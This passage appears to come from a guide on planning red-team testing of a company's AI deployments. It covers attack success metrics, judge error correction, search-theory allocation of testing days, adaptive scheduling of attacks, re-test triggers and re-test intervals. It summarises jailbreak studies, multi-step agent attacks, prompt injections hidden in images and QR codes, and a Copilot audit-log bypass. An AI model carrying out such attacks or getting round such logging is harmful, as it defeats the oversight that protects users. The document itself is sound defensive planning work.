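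They found a similar mistake in a published comparison of an attack that scored 89% with 392 tries at each goal and one that scored 31% with a single try. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, they sent each harmful request to Llama 2 7B 50 times without any tricks, using a very random sampling setting. At least one try worked for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

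Some test goals are not harmful. One well-known set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. The set also has ten requests about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of them. A product may therefore score badly on such a test because it helps with harmless requests.

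The judge can also make equally safe products look different. Suppose half of the attacks on each of two products truly succeed, and the judge grades 80% of the answers correctly for both. For the first product, it catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly marks 16% of the harmless ones. For the second, the figures are 90% and 30%. The expected score is:

score = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

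The first product scores 46% and the second scores 60%. This may happen, for example, when one product adds warnings to its answers and the judge has trouble scoring them. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge that followed fixed rules gave Claude Haiku a rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, but with ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

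To make two scores comparable, the team should use the same goals, the same number of tries and the same definition of success, and confirm that achieving each goal would really be harmful. A person should also grade a random sample of answers from each product to measure the judge's errors there. The team can then correct each score:

true rate = (score − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

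In the example, this gives 50% for both products.

The team can realistically meet these conditions for the 28 assistants that share a model and a harness, because it can give them all the same goals. The refund assistant and the job-advert tool have few goals in common, so the team should use each score only to decide whether that product needs a closer look.

Kaur notes that this critique is qualitative, so it doesn't show how far wrong a typical comparison is. An individual finding still counts whatever the score was, and a rough ranking may still be better than none. But Microsoft, where Chouldechova and colleagues work, accepts in its 2026 transparency report that common red-teaming metrics and AI judges can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

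### What still needs an expert

An automated scan tests only the goals it is given, and AI products keep failing in ways that nobody had listed. After 12 months of attacking deployed agents, Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to its list of agent failures. Software can search for more examples of a known category, but recognizing that several odd failures belong to a new one is still largely expert work.

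Specialists also have to judge some of the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a text contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Models have improved a lot since that paper came out in January 2025, but in the year to June 2026 Microsoft still worked with eight firms and government institutes with specialist knowledge of dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

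Attacks through several components used to clearly require human experts, but automated tools now seem able to take on some of this work. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (August 2026) tests software that studies the steps an agent took and rewrites the attack to push the agent further off course. The paper reports that this software beat both fixed attack templates and other automated methods. Handwritten templates sometimes suited one workflow but did not work reliably across tasks. The main experiment targeted a very small model, so the advantage could be smaller against a well-defended product. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes automated research that found vulnerabilities in agents in real use.

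Part of the remaining gap may come from how people instruct the software. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares instructions for human red teams with those for AI agents. The instructions for humans tend to concern a particular field and often specify the expertise needed. Those for agents are usually about harm in general, and might tell the agent to act as an "expert" without saying what the expert should know. A team that wants to scan a medical assistant could have a doctor write the goals and the grading rules, which would take much less of the doctor's time than reading every answer.

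For now, the company can reasonably use software to try known attacks on every deployment, including tedious variations in wording and language. Experts should choose the goals, explore new abilities and follow up strange results. They should also keep attacking high-risk products themselves, partly because software trained only to succeed tends to repeat the same few attacks. Majumdar and colleagues propose a similar division, in which software does much of the routine testing and people from several fields examine the whole system.

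### When checking takes longer than attacking

For familiar attacks, checking alerts is now slower than producing them. The scan in the Llama Scout study took three hours and produced 573 results. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 18 eight-hour days. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that AI judges can invent problems or exaggerate their severity, so someone has to check at least some of the results.

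Many alerts will be duplicates. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' experiments, 20 copies of the search found four types of attack. Running 100 copies raised the number of attacks to 54, but all were of the same four types. The team could group its alerts and check a few from each group, though it might miss an unusual flaw that the software had grouped with ordinary ones.

The team can also make the scan stricter, so that it flags fewer deployments. The table again assumes that 20 of the 200 are flawed and that an expert needs two days to check each flagged one.

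| Setting | Flawed deployments caught | False alarms | Days of checking | Flawed deployments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 50%, with 5% false alarms | 10 | 9 | 38 | 10 |
| Medium: catches 70%, with 20% false alarms | 14 | 36 | 100 | 6 |
| Loose: catches 90%, with 50% false alarms | 18 | 90 | 216 | 2 |

The team has 80 spare days a year but needs some of them for emergencies. That leaves enough time for the strict setting, or perhaps the medium one if many of the flagged products are due for an expert test anyway. Cancelling the 20 random checks to make time for the medium setting would be a mistake, because those checks can reveal what the scan misses.

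Product teams also have limited time. If the scan leads to 14 findings and the team can fix only seven, another scan next month will mostly lengthen the queue. This backlog lowers f in the formula for the value of a test. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" when nobody tracks the problems, fixes them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones.

Software can do some of the checking after a repair. In May, Microsoft (2026) released RAMPART, a tool that lets developers turn a red team's finding into a test that runs automatically as they change the product. An expert then doesn't have to repeat the attack by hand after each change, but an engineer still has to make the repair.

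## How deep to test before moving on

An expert testing a deployment has to decide when to move on to the next one. So far, the company has used round numbers of days for its deep, standard and light engagements. A better choice would depend on how quickly testing finds flaws, how much damage those flaws could do, and what else the expert could be testing.

### What makes a test deep

Depth is a combination of time, access, skill and the complexity of the attacks. The company might define its three levels like this:

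| | Light | Standard | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 person-days | 10 person-days | 40 person-days |
| Access | Whatever a customer has | Also test accounts, instructions and logs | Also source code, and filters the team can switch off |
| Skill | One generalist | One AI security expert | Experts in AI and conventional security, with a specialist if needed |
| Attacks | Known tricks, one step each | Attacks adapted to the product | Chains in which each step depends on the last |

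*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, which range from thirty minutes of work to two weeks. Some have a fixed number of queries, and others continue until the results settle. The testers include members of the public and licensed professionals. Some testers can only type into a chat window, while others can connect their own software to an agent in real use. Two people working for two weeks would put in 20 person-days, half as many as in this company's deep engagement.

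Tests with the same time, access and skill can still produce different results. The same researchers ran 22,500 simulated attacks with one attacking model and method, changing only the instructions. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions that included an explicit definition of harm produced fewer. A report that gives only the number of days spent testing therefore leaves out much of what a reader needs to know.

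### The detection curve

Search theory, which covers how long to look for something, began with the US Navy's hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. *Search Theory* (Morse, 1974) starts with a person scanning an area by eye. If each glimpse independently has a chance g of spotting the target, the chance of spotting it within n glimpses is 1 − (1 − g)^n, which is almost exactly 1 − e^(−ng) when g is small.

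A red team can replace glimpses with days. If a deployment has a serious flaw, the detection probability after t days is:

d(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ (lambda) is the detection rate. When λ is 0.05, each day has about a 5% chance of finding a flaw that the earlier days missed.

| Days of testing | Detection probability | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 39 points |
| 20 | 63% | 24 points |
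| 40 | 86% | 23 points |
| 80 | 98% | 12 points |

The second 20 days of testing add little more than a third as much as the first 20, because the team has probably found the flaw already.

Part of the waste comes from looking in the same place twice. Morse reports that a person looking for a book on randomly arranged shelves scans 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, someone glancing at random around a bookcase of 3,000 books has a 63% chance of finding the right one within 20 minutes. Searching the shelves in order at the same speed, without overlooking a title, would guarantee finding it in that time. A red team can get closer to the orderly search by keeping a shared record of what it has tried, but it can't fully match it because an attack that failed once may work later.

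To estimate λ, the team could hide deliberate flaws in copies of its products and record how long testers take to find them. With a λ of 0.05, testers should find half of the flaws within 14 days. The team can also use data from past engagements, but the average time to a finding makes testing look faster than it is because it leaves out the flaws nobody found.

### Splitting 40 days between two agents

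Suppose the team has 40 days for two agents, one that orders supplies and one that issues refunds. A test that never misses would be worth $1.2 million for the ordering agent and $0.4 million for the refund agent. These amounts are p × f × L in the formula for the value of a test. For both agents, λ is 0.05.

The first day on the ordering agent is worth about $58,500, and the first day on the refund agent is worth $19,500, so the team should start with the ordering agent. Each day there is worth about 5% less than the one before, and after 22 days the next one is also worth $19,500. The team should then split the remaining 18 days equally, for a total of 31 days on the ordering agent and 9 on the refund agent.

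| Ordering agent | Refund agent | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 0 days | $1.04 million |
| 35 days | 5 days | $1.08 million |
| 31 days | 9 days | $1.09 million |
| 25 days | 15 days | $1.07 million |
| 20 days | 20 days | $1.01 million |

The general rule is that the next day should be worth the same everywhere the team is testing. If it were worth more on one agent than on the other, the team could prevent more loss by moving a day. Writing V for the amount at stake, the value of a little more testing after t days is λVe^(−λt) per day. Setting this equal for the two agents gives:

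t₁ − t₂ = ln(V₁/V₂) / λ = ln 3 / 0.05 ≈ 22 days

In the best split, one more day of testing is worth about $12,700 on either agent. With more than two deployments, the team can use a spreadsheet to assign days one at a time, each to the deployment where it is worth most. Some deployments may get none.

The mathematician Bernard Koopman solved the original version of this problem, in which a searcher divides a fixed amount of effort among places where a target might be. He published the solution in a journal article (Koopman, 1957) similar in content to a chapter of a confidential navy report. According to *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016), researchers regard this work as the starting point for the field of optimal resource allocation.

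The table also suggests that the exact split matters little, since moving four or six days from the best one reduces the loss prevented by only about 1% or 2%. Wrong inputs can reduce it more. If the refund agent actually had $1.2 million at stake too, the 31–9 split would prevent $1.38 million of loss, while an even split would prevent $1.52 million.

An error in λ can leave the split unchanged and still make the forecast badly wrong. If the true λ for the ordering agent were 0.02, the best split would again be about 31 and 9 days, but the team would prevent only $0.70 million of loss. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) examines this problem in search theory and gives examples where the real chance of success under the best plan always equals the planner's calculated chance, and others where it never does.

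### When one deployment should get all the time

The calculation assumes that useful testing starts on the first day, but testers often have to request accounts, read documentation and set up a safe copy of the product first. If each agent needed five days of preparation, dividing the 40 days between two agents would leave only 30 for attacks, and the best division would prevent $0.95 million of loss. Spending all 40 days on the ordering agent would prevent $0.99 million, because the team would prepare only once. In this example, dividing the time is no longer the better choice once preparation takes about three days per agent.

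The team has less reason to concentrate on one agent if both use the same harness and the team can prepare for both at once.

Slow early progress is also a reason to spend more time on fewer deployments. The exponential curve rises fastest on the first day, which is realistic for simple tricks but not for an attack that needs several steps. In the Microsoft operation that extracted private user data, the team had to learn the names of internal functions before it could call them.

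Imagine two agents with equal amounts at stake, each with a flaw that takes two successive discoveries to exploit. Each discovery takes ten days on average. The chance of completing both within t days is:

1 − e^(−t/10) × (1 + t/10)

With 20 days, the team has a 59% chance of finding a flaw if it spends them all on one agent. If it splits them equally between two agents, its chance is only 26% per agent, so it can expect to find 0.53 flaws instead of 0.59. With 40 days, an equal split is better. The team would find 1.19 flaws on average by spending 20 days on each agent, compared with 0.91 by spending all 40 on one.

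De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended Koopman's work to detection curves of any shape. He thought the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some other uses. For a red team, this means it shouldn't spend 10 days on a product whose likely flaws take 20 days to find. It should either spend all 20 or test something else.

### Each new flaw costs more than the last

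A single detection rate also implies that all flaws are equally hard to find, but in ordinary software some are harder to find than others. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years' worth of computer time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They found that doubling the number of machines would find the same vulnerabilities in half the time, but finding more vulnerabilities in the same time required exponentially more machines. Each additional vulnerability might require twice as many machines as the last.

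Their explanation starts with the same formula as Morse's glimpses, but applies it to random inputs. Some flaws, though, are far easier to trigger than others. Suppose a program has five flaws, triggered by one input in 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 respectively. On average, 1,000 inputs will find 2.7 of these flaws and 10,000 will find 3.7, so ten times as much work finds one more flaw.

Böhme and Falk simulated running hundreds of machines on each program by compressing the timings of existing runs. This assumes the machines could share work without any delay, so finding new flaws would take more computing power in practice. On the other hand, a fuzzer generates inputs partly at random, while an expert whose attempts keep failing can think of a different approach.

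The mixture of easy and hard flaws affects whether the team should extend an engagement. The payment agent in the earlier examples had $1.2 million at stake before detection and a 60% chance of detection in 40 days. At least two curves fit that 60% chance. In one, the team can find every flaw but works slowly, with a λ of 0.023. In the other, it finds flaws faster, with a λ of 0.088, but its methods cannot find 38% of them however long it tries.

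| | Slow, but can find everything | Fast, but can find only 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Detected after 2 days | 4% | 10% |
| Detected after 10 days | 20% | 36% |
| Detected after 40 days | 60% | 60% |
| Detected after 80 days | 84% | 62% |
| Value of the 41st day | $10,900 | $1,900 |

Using the earlier inputs, the first day of testing the customer assistant is worth about $6,700. The team should test the payment agent for about 62 days before moving to the assistant if the slow curve is right, or 26 days if the fast curve is right. Knowing that deep tests catch 60% of flaws isn't enough to choose between these plans. The team also needs to know when its findings tend to come, so it should record the day of each one.

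If the fast curve is right, adding a second tester could be more useful than giving the first one more days. One tester would find 60% of flaws in 40 days, while two working separately for 20 days each would find 76% if their blind spots were unrelated. Testers learn many of the same tricks, so the actual gain would be smaller.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes et al., 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that carry out penetration tests. The study tried several combinations of testing software and model on three deliberately vulnerable applications with 108 known flaws, and no combination found every flaw in a single run. Combining the findings from three runs of Strix with Claude Sonnet, and counting each flaw once, nearly doubled the share of flaws found. PentAGI with the same model accumulated so many false alarms over three runs that its combined score was worse than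 its average score for a single run. Repeating a test makes sense only if the new findings are worth the time it takes to check them.

### An experiment with many targets and with two

Security experts like to pick a piece of software and study it in depth. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues compared this habit with a broader search. In November 2019, they divided 12 people from US Cyber Command into two teams of six. For about a week, one team studied two programs from an operating system for internet routers. The other team could choose from roughly 1,000 programs in the same system and had instructions to give up quickly on difficult ones. Then the teams swapped strategies.

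Their main task was to build harnesses, small programs that connect a fuzzer to the software under test. Nosco and colleagues then ran every harness three times for 24 hours and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team | Strategy | Harnesses built | Bugs found in the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two programs | 8 | 3, 2 and 3 |
| A | Many programs | 42 | 31, 23 and 40 |
| B | Many programs | 61 | 42, 49 and 40 |
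| B | Two programs | 12 | 4, 4 and 4 |

The broad search found roughly ten times as many bugs, and they included more serious types. The comparison favours the broad search, since 1,000 programs contain more bugs than two and the two were harder than average. Nosco and colleagues accept this but argue that it is why people shouldn't commit to a single target too early. But a red team also cares where the bugs are. The two programs accept network connections by default, so a flaw in one could matter more than dozens in software that few people install.

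The division of labour may be more useful to a small red team than the bug count. Beginners did the simplest useful work on each program, and when they got stuck, they wrote down what they had learned and moved the program to a queue for someone more experienced. The company could similarly have junior testers or product engineers spend the first two days on each deployment. Its five experts would then start with working accounts, notes and a list of failed attacks, which would also reduce the preparation time that makes splitting an engagement inefficient.

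### Letting early results decide

The 31–9 split is set in advance. A team can often do better by adjusting the split as results arrive, but then it has to decide how far to trust a few early results. If it always returns to the deployment that has failed most often, it may never discover that one it has barely tested is worse.

Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, deals with this by making choices partly at random. The less the team knows about an option, the more the random draws vary. For each test scenario, the software keeps two numbers, both starting at 1. It adds 1 to the first after a failure and 1 to the second after a success. Together they define a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is. The software then repeats four steps:

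1. Draw one plausible failure rate at random for each scenario.
2. Multiply each by a score for how much harm a failure would do.
3. Run the scenario with the highest result.
4. Update that scenario's two numbers and start again.

In this invented example, the software has tested two scenarios four times each and has not yet tried the third.

| Scenario | Harm score | Failures and successes so far | The two numbers | Rate drawn | Harm × rate |
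|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for an upgrade | 5 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Look up a flight | 1 | 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Change a passenger's name | 3 | None | 1 and 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 |

The software runs the name change next. If the agent handles it correctly, that scenario's numbers become 1 and 2, so high draws become less likely. The software will probably test the upgrade again soon because a failure there is so harmful. The flight lookup fails most often, but the software rarely picks it because its failures do little harm.

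In September, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, 2026) tried this on 70 airline customer-service scenarios. They replayed 824 recorded trials of an agent built on GPT-4o to see what each method would have found. Harm scores ran from 1 for a read-only request to 5 for an irreversible action. Their best version of Thompson sampling also used facts known before any test, such as whether a scenario involved a payment, to predict failures in scenarios it hadn't tried. The table compares each method's total harm score with the highest possible total for the same number of trials.

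| Method | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every scenario equally | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Simple risk rule: harm score × failure rate so far | 82% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with prior facts | 86% | 90% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, most of the gain came from considering harm and past failures at all. The simple rule, which also tried a random scenario 10% of the time, was only four percentage points behind, and a small team could apply it by hand. Equal testing used 34% of its trials on scenarios that never failed in any recording, compared with under 3% for Thompson sampling.

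These percentages count every failed trial as a new discovery, but a red team most wants to find new problems. If one payment scenario fails ten times, those failures add 50 points, even though the team learned about the problem the first time and perhaps needed two more trials to reproduce it. Equal testing ran 50 different scenarios once each, and the paper's cost figures imply that about 22 of them failed. Thompson sampling produced about 44 failures, but many could have been repeats of the same scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that more failures don't necessarily mean more kinds of failure.

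A red team could correct this by taking a scenario off the list once it has reproduced the failure, and putting the scenario back once somebody has fixed the failure. It could also lower the harm scores of similar scenarios that probably share the cause.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and it failed in about 42% of the recorded trials. A current agent might fail in one trial in 100. Fifty trials would then usually produce at most one failure, which is too little for any method to learn from, and the team would have to rely on its harm scores and the facts it had before testing. The recorded scenarios were ordinary customer requests, and nobody was attacking the agent.

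Thompson sampling suits a small team best inside an automated scan, where results arrive in minutes. The company's experts complete only 52 engagements a year, but they can still adjust in a simpler way by spending five days on each of three similar agents and giving the next 25 days to whichever looks weakest. If the agents need long preparation, though, even this may waste too much time.

### Choosing the next attack

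Within one deployment, the team also has to choose which attacks to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) tests four ways of ordering 30 known attacks when the tester has only five attempts at each harmful request. The simplest method starts with the attacks that have succeeded most often. Thompson sampling adjusts that order after each request. A third method has a language model choose attacks that suit the request, and the fourth combines the model's choices with feedback from earlier results.

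The table shows the share of requests for which an attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded within five attempts.

| Method | No added defence | With the LlamaGuard filter |
|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77% | 19% |
| Thompson sampling | 78% | 25% |
| Language model's choice | 79% | 28% |
| Language model with feedback | 80% | 35% |

Without the filter, ordering attacks by past success rate worked almost as well as any other method and far better than a random order, which succeeded for only 19% of requests. With the filter, the attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. Feedback partly made up for the outdated ranking.

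A team that scans 28 assistants can therefore start with the attacks that worked on the first one. If those attacks stop working on an assistant with a new filter, the team should question its list of attacks before concluding that the assistant is safe. The study used a fixed set of attacks, so an expert who designed a new attack for that filter might have done better than any of the four methods.

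### When to stop

The equal-value rule also works as a stopping rule. The team should leave a deployment when another day there is worth less than the best use of that day elsewhere. For the ordering agent, an expert's salary hardly affects when the team should leave.

| What the expert's next day is worth elsewhere | Days to spend on the ordering agent |
|---|---|
| $1,500, the cost of employing the expert | 74 |
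| $5,000 | 50 |
| $12,700 | 31 |

This table omits some costs. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* also counts the one-time cost of setting up testing and the cost of managing each bug, and compares the total with the cost of responding to missed vulnerabilities. A red team whose findings wait months for a repair should stop earlier than the table suggests, because another finding is worth less.

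Many days without finding a serious flaw are a weaker reason to move on than they may seem. The $12,700 is an average calculated before testing starts, and it includes cases in which the team has already found the flaw by day 31. If the ordering agent had a 30% chance of a serious flaw at the start and the team has found nothing in 31 days, the next day of testing is worth about $16,700.

The team may already know that a flaw exists, perhaps because customers' records have leaked and nobody can explain how. In that case, if the exponential curve is right, another day of testing without finding it doesn't lower the value of the next day. Iida (1984) analysed a search in which every hour has a cost and finding the target earns a reward, and concluded that if the reward is large enough, the searcher should continue until they find the target.

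The team can turn all this into a few rules and agree on them with the product's owner before it starts:

- Set a maximum number of days, using the equal-value rule. A high-tier product must also get the minimum its tier requires.
- After about a fifth of the time, check whether the testers have the access they need. If they don't, pause the engagement until the owner provides it. Days spent waiting for a password shouldn't count as testing.
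- Stop early if a finding has already settled what the company will do. If the owner is going to withdraw the agent and rebuild its payment system, further attacks on the old system are mostly wasted.
- Extend the engagement if the last few days produced a new kind of flaw or completed one step of a longer attack. If they produced only variations on an old finding, change the method or the tester.

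Without the last rule, a fixed deadline would end multi-step attacks just as they were about to succeed. But testers nearly always feel close to a breakthrough, so someone outside the engagement should approve the extension. In its request, the team should name the step it has completed and the one it will try next.

### What a clean result permits

Suppose that before testing, an agent has a 30% chance of having a serious flaw. The table shows how much a clean result lowers that chance, depending on how quickly the team finds flaws in that kind of product.

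| Clean test | Chance of a flaw if λ is 0.05 | Chance of a flaw if λ is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Light, 2 days | 28% | 29% |
| Standard, 10 days | 21% | 26% |
| Deep, 40 days | 5% | 16% |

A light test that finds no problems shows only that a few well-known tricks failed, so it should change almost no decisions. It can justify leaving a low-tier tool as it is, which the company would probably have done anyway, but not launching an agent that spends money, moving a product to a lower tier or cancelling a deeper test.

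A standard test can support launching a medium-tier product with the permissions it had during the test. The remaining 21% or 26% would be alarming for an agent that might lose $5 million, but may be acceptable for an assistant that can do only limited damage and has someone watching its logs.

After a clean deep test, the company could reasonably launch a high-tier agent, preferably with a low spending limit for the first few months. Whether a 5% or 16% chance of a remaining flaw is low enough depends on the possible loss. With $5 million at risk, even a 5% chance means an expected loss of $250,000. More days of testing may not help much if the team's methods can't find some flaws. On the payment agent's fast curve, where the team can find only 62% of flaws, no amount of clean testing would bring the chance below 14%.

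Attackers can also spend more time than the team did. A hundred hobbyists who each try for half a day put in 50 person-days, which is more than a deep engagement takes. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence of safety for a tool that 20 employees use than for one that anyone on the internet can attack.

Adaptive methods give few trials to scenarios that look safe early on, so those scenarios end up with short, clean histories that are especially easy to misread. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury say that people should treat such a scenario as unexamined, not as verified safe. The team's records should therefore show the time spent, the number of attempts behind each clean result, the access the testers had and the attacks they tried.

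## When an old result stops counting

A clean test becomes weaker evidence every month. Suppose a customer assistant had a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and a clean ten-day test cut that to 21%. If new serious flaws appear at random, on average one every two years, the chance is back to 30% after three months. It rises to 52% after a year and 82% after three years, when the company's rotation brings the red team back to a medium-tier product.

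The chance that a deployment has a serious flaw t years after its test is 1 − (1 − r) × e^(−μt), where r is the chance that a flaw remained after the test and μ is the number of new serious flaws a year. This assumes that nobody finds and repairs a flaw in the meantime.

New flaws can appear even if the developers change nothing, because the material a product reads and the people who use it also change. An assistant that reads suppliers' websites is exposed to anything added to them after the test. Microsoft found that health questions dominate the use of Copilot on phones, and that nearly one in five health conversations involves someone assessing their own symptoms. Testing a general assistant for leaks and insults doesn't cover its use as a symptom checker.

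Attack methods also change. In 2025, people reporting problems to Microsoft's security response centre used prompt injections hidden in audio, images and QR codes more often than before. An assistant that accepts images could have passed all of a red team's tests in 2024 and failed the same team's tests in 2025.

### What a new model version can break

The company that supplies the base model usually makes the largest change. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent the same 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models using two automated methods. One method rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, while the other tried many versions, using the model's replies to choose the next. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

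| Model, oldest first | Persuasion | Adaptive search | Both methods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | 8.2% |

Fable 5.1 is a minor update of Fable 5, but attacks on it succeeded three times as often. Franco tested it some months later with a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the rise but probably not all of it. A better attacker should have helped with both persuasion and adaptive search, but success by persuasion rose 18-fold while success by adaptive search less than doubled.

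Rerunning the attacks that worked on an old version is the easiest way to test a new one, but it can make the new version look safer than it is. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), software developed a separate collection of attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed each collection on the other three. Fresh attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time, depending on the model, and replayed ones only 1.4% to 7.9%. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the replayed collections included attacks that had failed on their original target. Even so, a team that only replayed old attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen a success rate of about 5% and missed that the model was the weakest of the four.

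The weak spots also changed between model versions. Misinformation attacks succeeded 17% of the time on Gemma 2 and 80% on Gemma 3, while cybercrime attacks fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4. These figures are rough, because each model had three runs and a larger model often disagreed with the AI judge. Mitra claims only that the results point in a consistent direction.

The study's data suggest that fixed benchmarks could detect the decline between generations, although Mitra argues they would miss it. When the software sent 400 harmful requests without any tricks, 5.2% succeeded on Gemma 2 and 11.3% on Gemma 3. A fixed set of plain requests could have given a warning with little effort, although it wouldn't have shown how bad the problem was.

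Skipping versions is risky too. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between how often AI-written code works and how often it is also secure. For three model families, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was narrower in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between. A company that tested only the first and newest versions would have missed the wider gap in a version its customers had been using.

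Sometimes a provider changes a model without announcing it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test. The next day, the model's answer to the same task failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain a single failure. A team that runs each test once can't tell which explanation is right.

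### Calendar re-tests and triggered ones

A calendar re-test happens on a date the team chose in advance. A triggered re-test follows a re-test trigger, which is a change or event after which an earlier test result no longer counts. Triggered re-tests are more efficient because the team looks for a new flaw before it has had long to do damage, but they happen only when somebody notices the change. Calendar re-tests cover updates that were unannounced or forgotten.

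*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of tests that covers a product's main tasks and past failures. Software reruns the tests whenever the company changes the model or its provider, the prompt templates, the way the product ranks retrieved documents, or a large part of the documents it searches. It checks for weaker refusals and new leaks rather than exact wording, which will differ anyway. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) also lists changes to the model's settings, the surrounding code, external tools and filters as reasons to retest.

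If every trigger led to a full engagement, the team would have no time for anything else. The table lists the smallest response that should be adequate for each trigger.

| Trigger | Smallest adequate response | When to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions or new settings | Software reruns the saved attacks | An attack works more often than before |
| A repair or a new filter | Rerun the original attack and several variations | A variation works |
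| A filter or instruction removed | Rerun every attack it used to stop | The product is in the high tier |
| New data that outsiders can write to | A light test of that route | The product can also act or read private data |
| Memory, or a new type of input | A light test | Nobody in the company has tested that feature before |
| Permission to send, spend or change things | Answer the tier questions again | The product moves to the high tier: full engagement |
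| A new group of users, or a new use | Answer the tier questions again, then a light test | The new use affects health, safety or rights |
| A new base model or version | Saved attacks on every product, fresh attacks on one product per harness | Fresh attacks work more often than before |
| A new kind of attack | Add it to the saved attacks and run it everywhere | It works on any product |
| An incident or an outside report | Try to reproduce it | It is real: full engagement, and check similar products |

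Trying to reproduce a report first saves a lot of work. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and only a little over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. But one real report can invalidate several old results. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the main audit log. Microsoft searched 90 million entries in another logging system, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. A red team that had relied on a log like that to decide whether attacks worked would also need to recheck any tests where the attack seemed to fail.

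Some re-assessments aren't the red team's choice. The EU has a rule on "substantial modification" of AI systems, and frontier AI labs set re-assessment points in their own safety frameworks. The company should schedule these re-assessments as a minimum, because legal definitions aren't designed to catch every change that matters to a red team. A lawyer might reasonably decide that a minor model update isn't a substantial modification, even if it triples the success rate of attacks. A revised framework can also trigger a re-assessment. Microsoft recently updated its Frontier Governance Framework to cover the risk of losing control of an AI system, so a test that didn't cover that risk can't count as a clean result under the new version.

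The company could use the inventory to link each test result to the model version, tools, data and instructions in use at the time, and have software mark the result as out of date when one of them changes. Clarity, a planning tool that Microsoft released in May, does something similar for design documents. It records which documents depend on which others, so if a team changes its description of the problem, the tool flags the analysis of possible failures for review.

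### How long to wait

The best interval between tests run on a fixed schedule balances the time testing takes against the damage flaws do before someone finds them.

Suppose the team tests a product every T years and each test costs c. Testing then costs c/T a year. New serious flaws appear at random, μ a year on average, and each costs the company ℓ a year until the next test. A flaw is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval, or T/2 years. The total yearly cost is:

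c/T + μ × ℓ × T/2

A longer interval lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + μℓ/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/(μℓ))

If a test costs $10,000, a new flaw appears every two years and each flaw costs $160,000 a year, then T = √(20,000/80,000) = 0.5 years, so the team should test every six months.

However, $10,000 may only be what the company pays for the work, which is nearly seven days of an expert's time at $1,500 a day. If the expert could prevent $6,000 of loss each day by working on another product, the test really costs $40,000, and the best interval between tests is a year.

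| Time between tests | Yearly loss from flaws | Total if a test costs $10,000 | Total if a test costs $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $10,000 | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| 6 months | $20,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 year | $40,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 years | $80,000 | $85,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 years | $120,000 | $123,000 | $133,000 |

The team doesn't need to find the best interval exactly, since waiting twice or half as long raises the total by only 25%. Because of the square root, if flaws in one product do four times as much harm as flaws in another, the team should test the first product only twice as often.

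The formula casts doubt on the company's plan to test medium-tier products every three years. With a ten-day test and the same flaws as in the example, three years would be the best interval only if a day of testing were worth $36,000 elsewhere, twice the average value of a day on the payment agent. So either most medium-tier products are much less dangerous than the one in the example, or the team should test them more often. It could start with yearly tests of the few assistants that would cause the largest losses.

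### When the formula's assumptions fail

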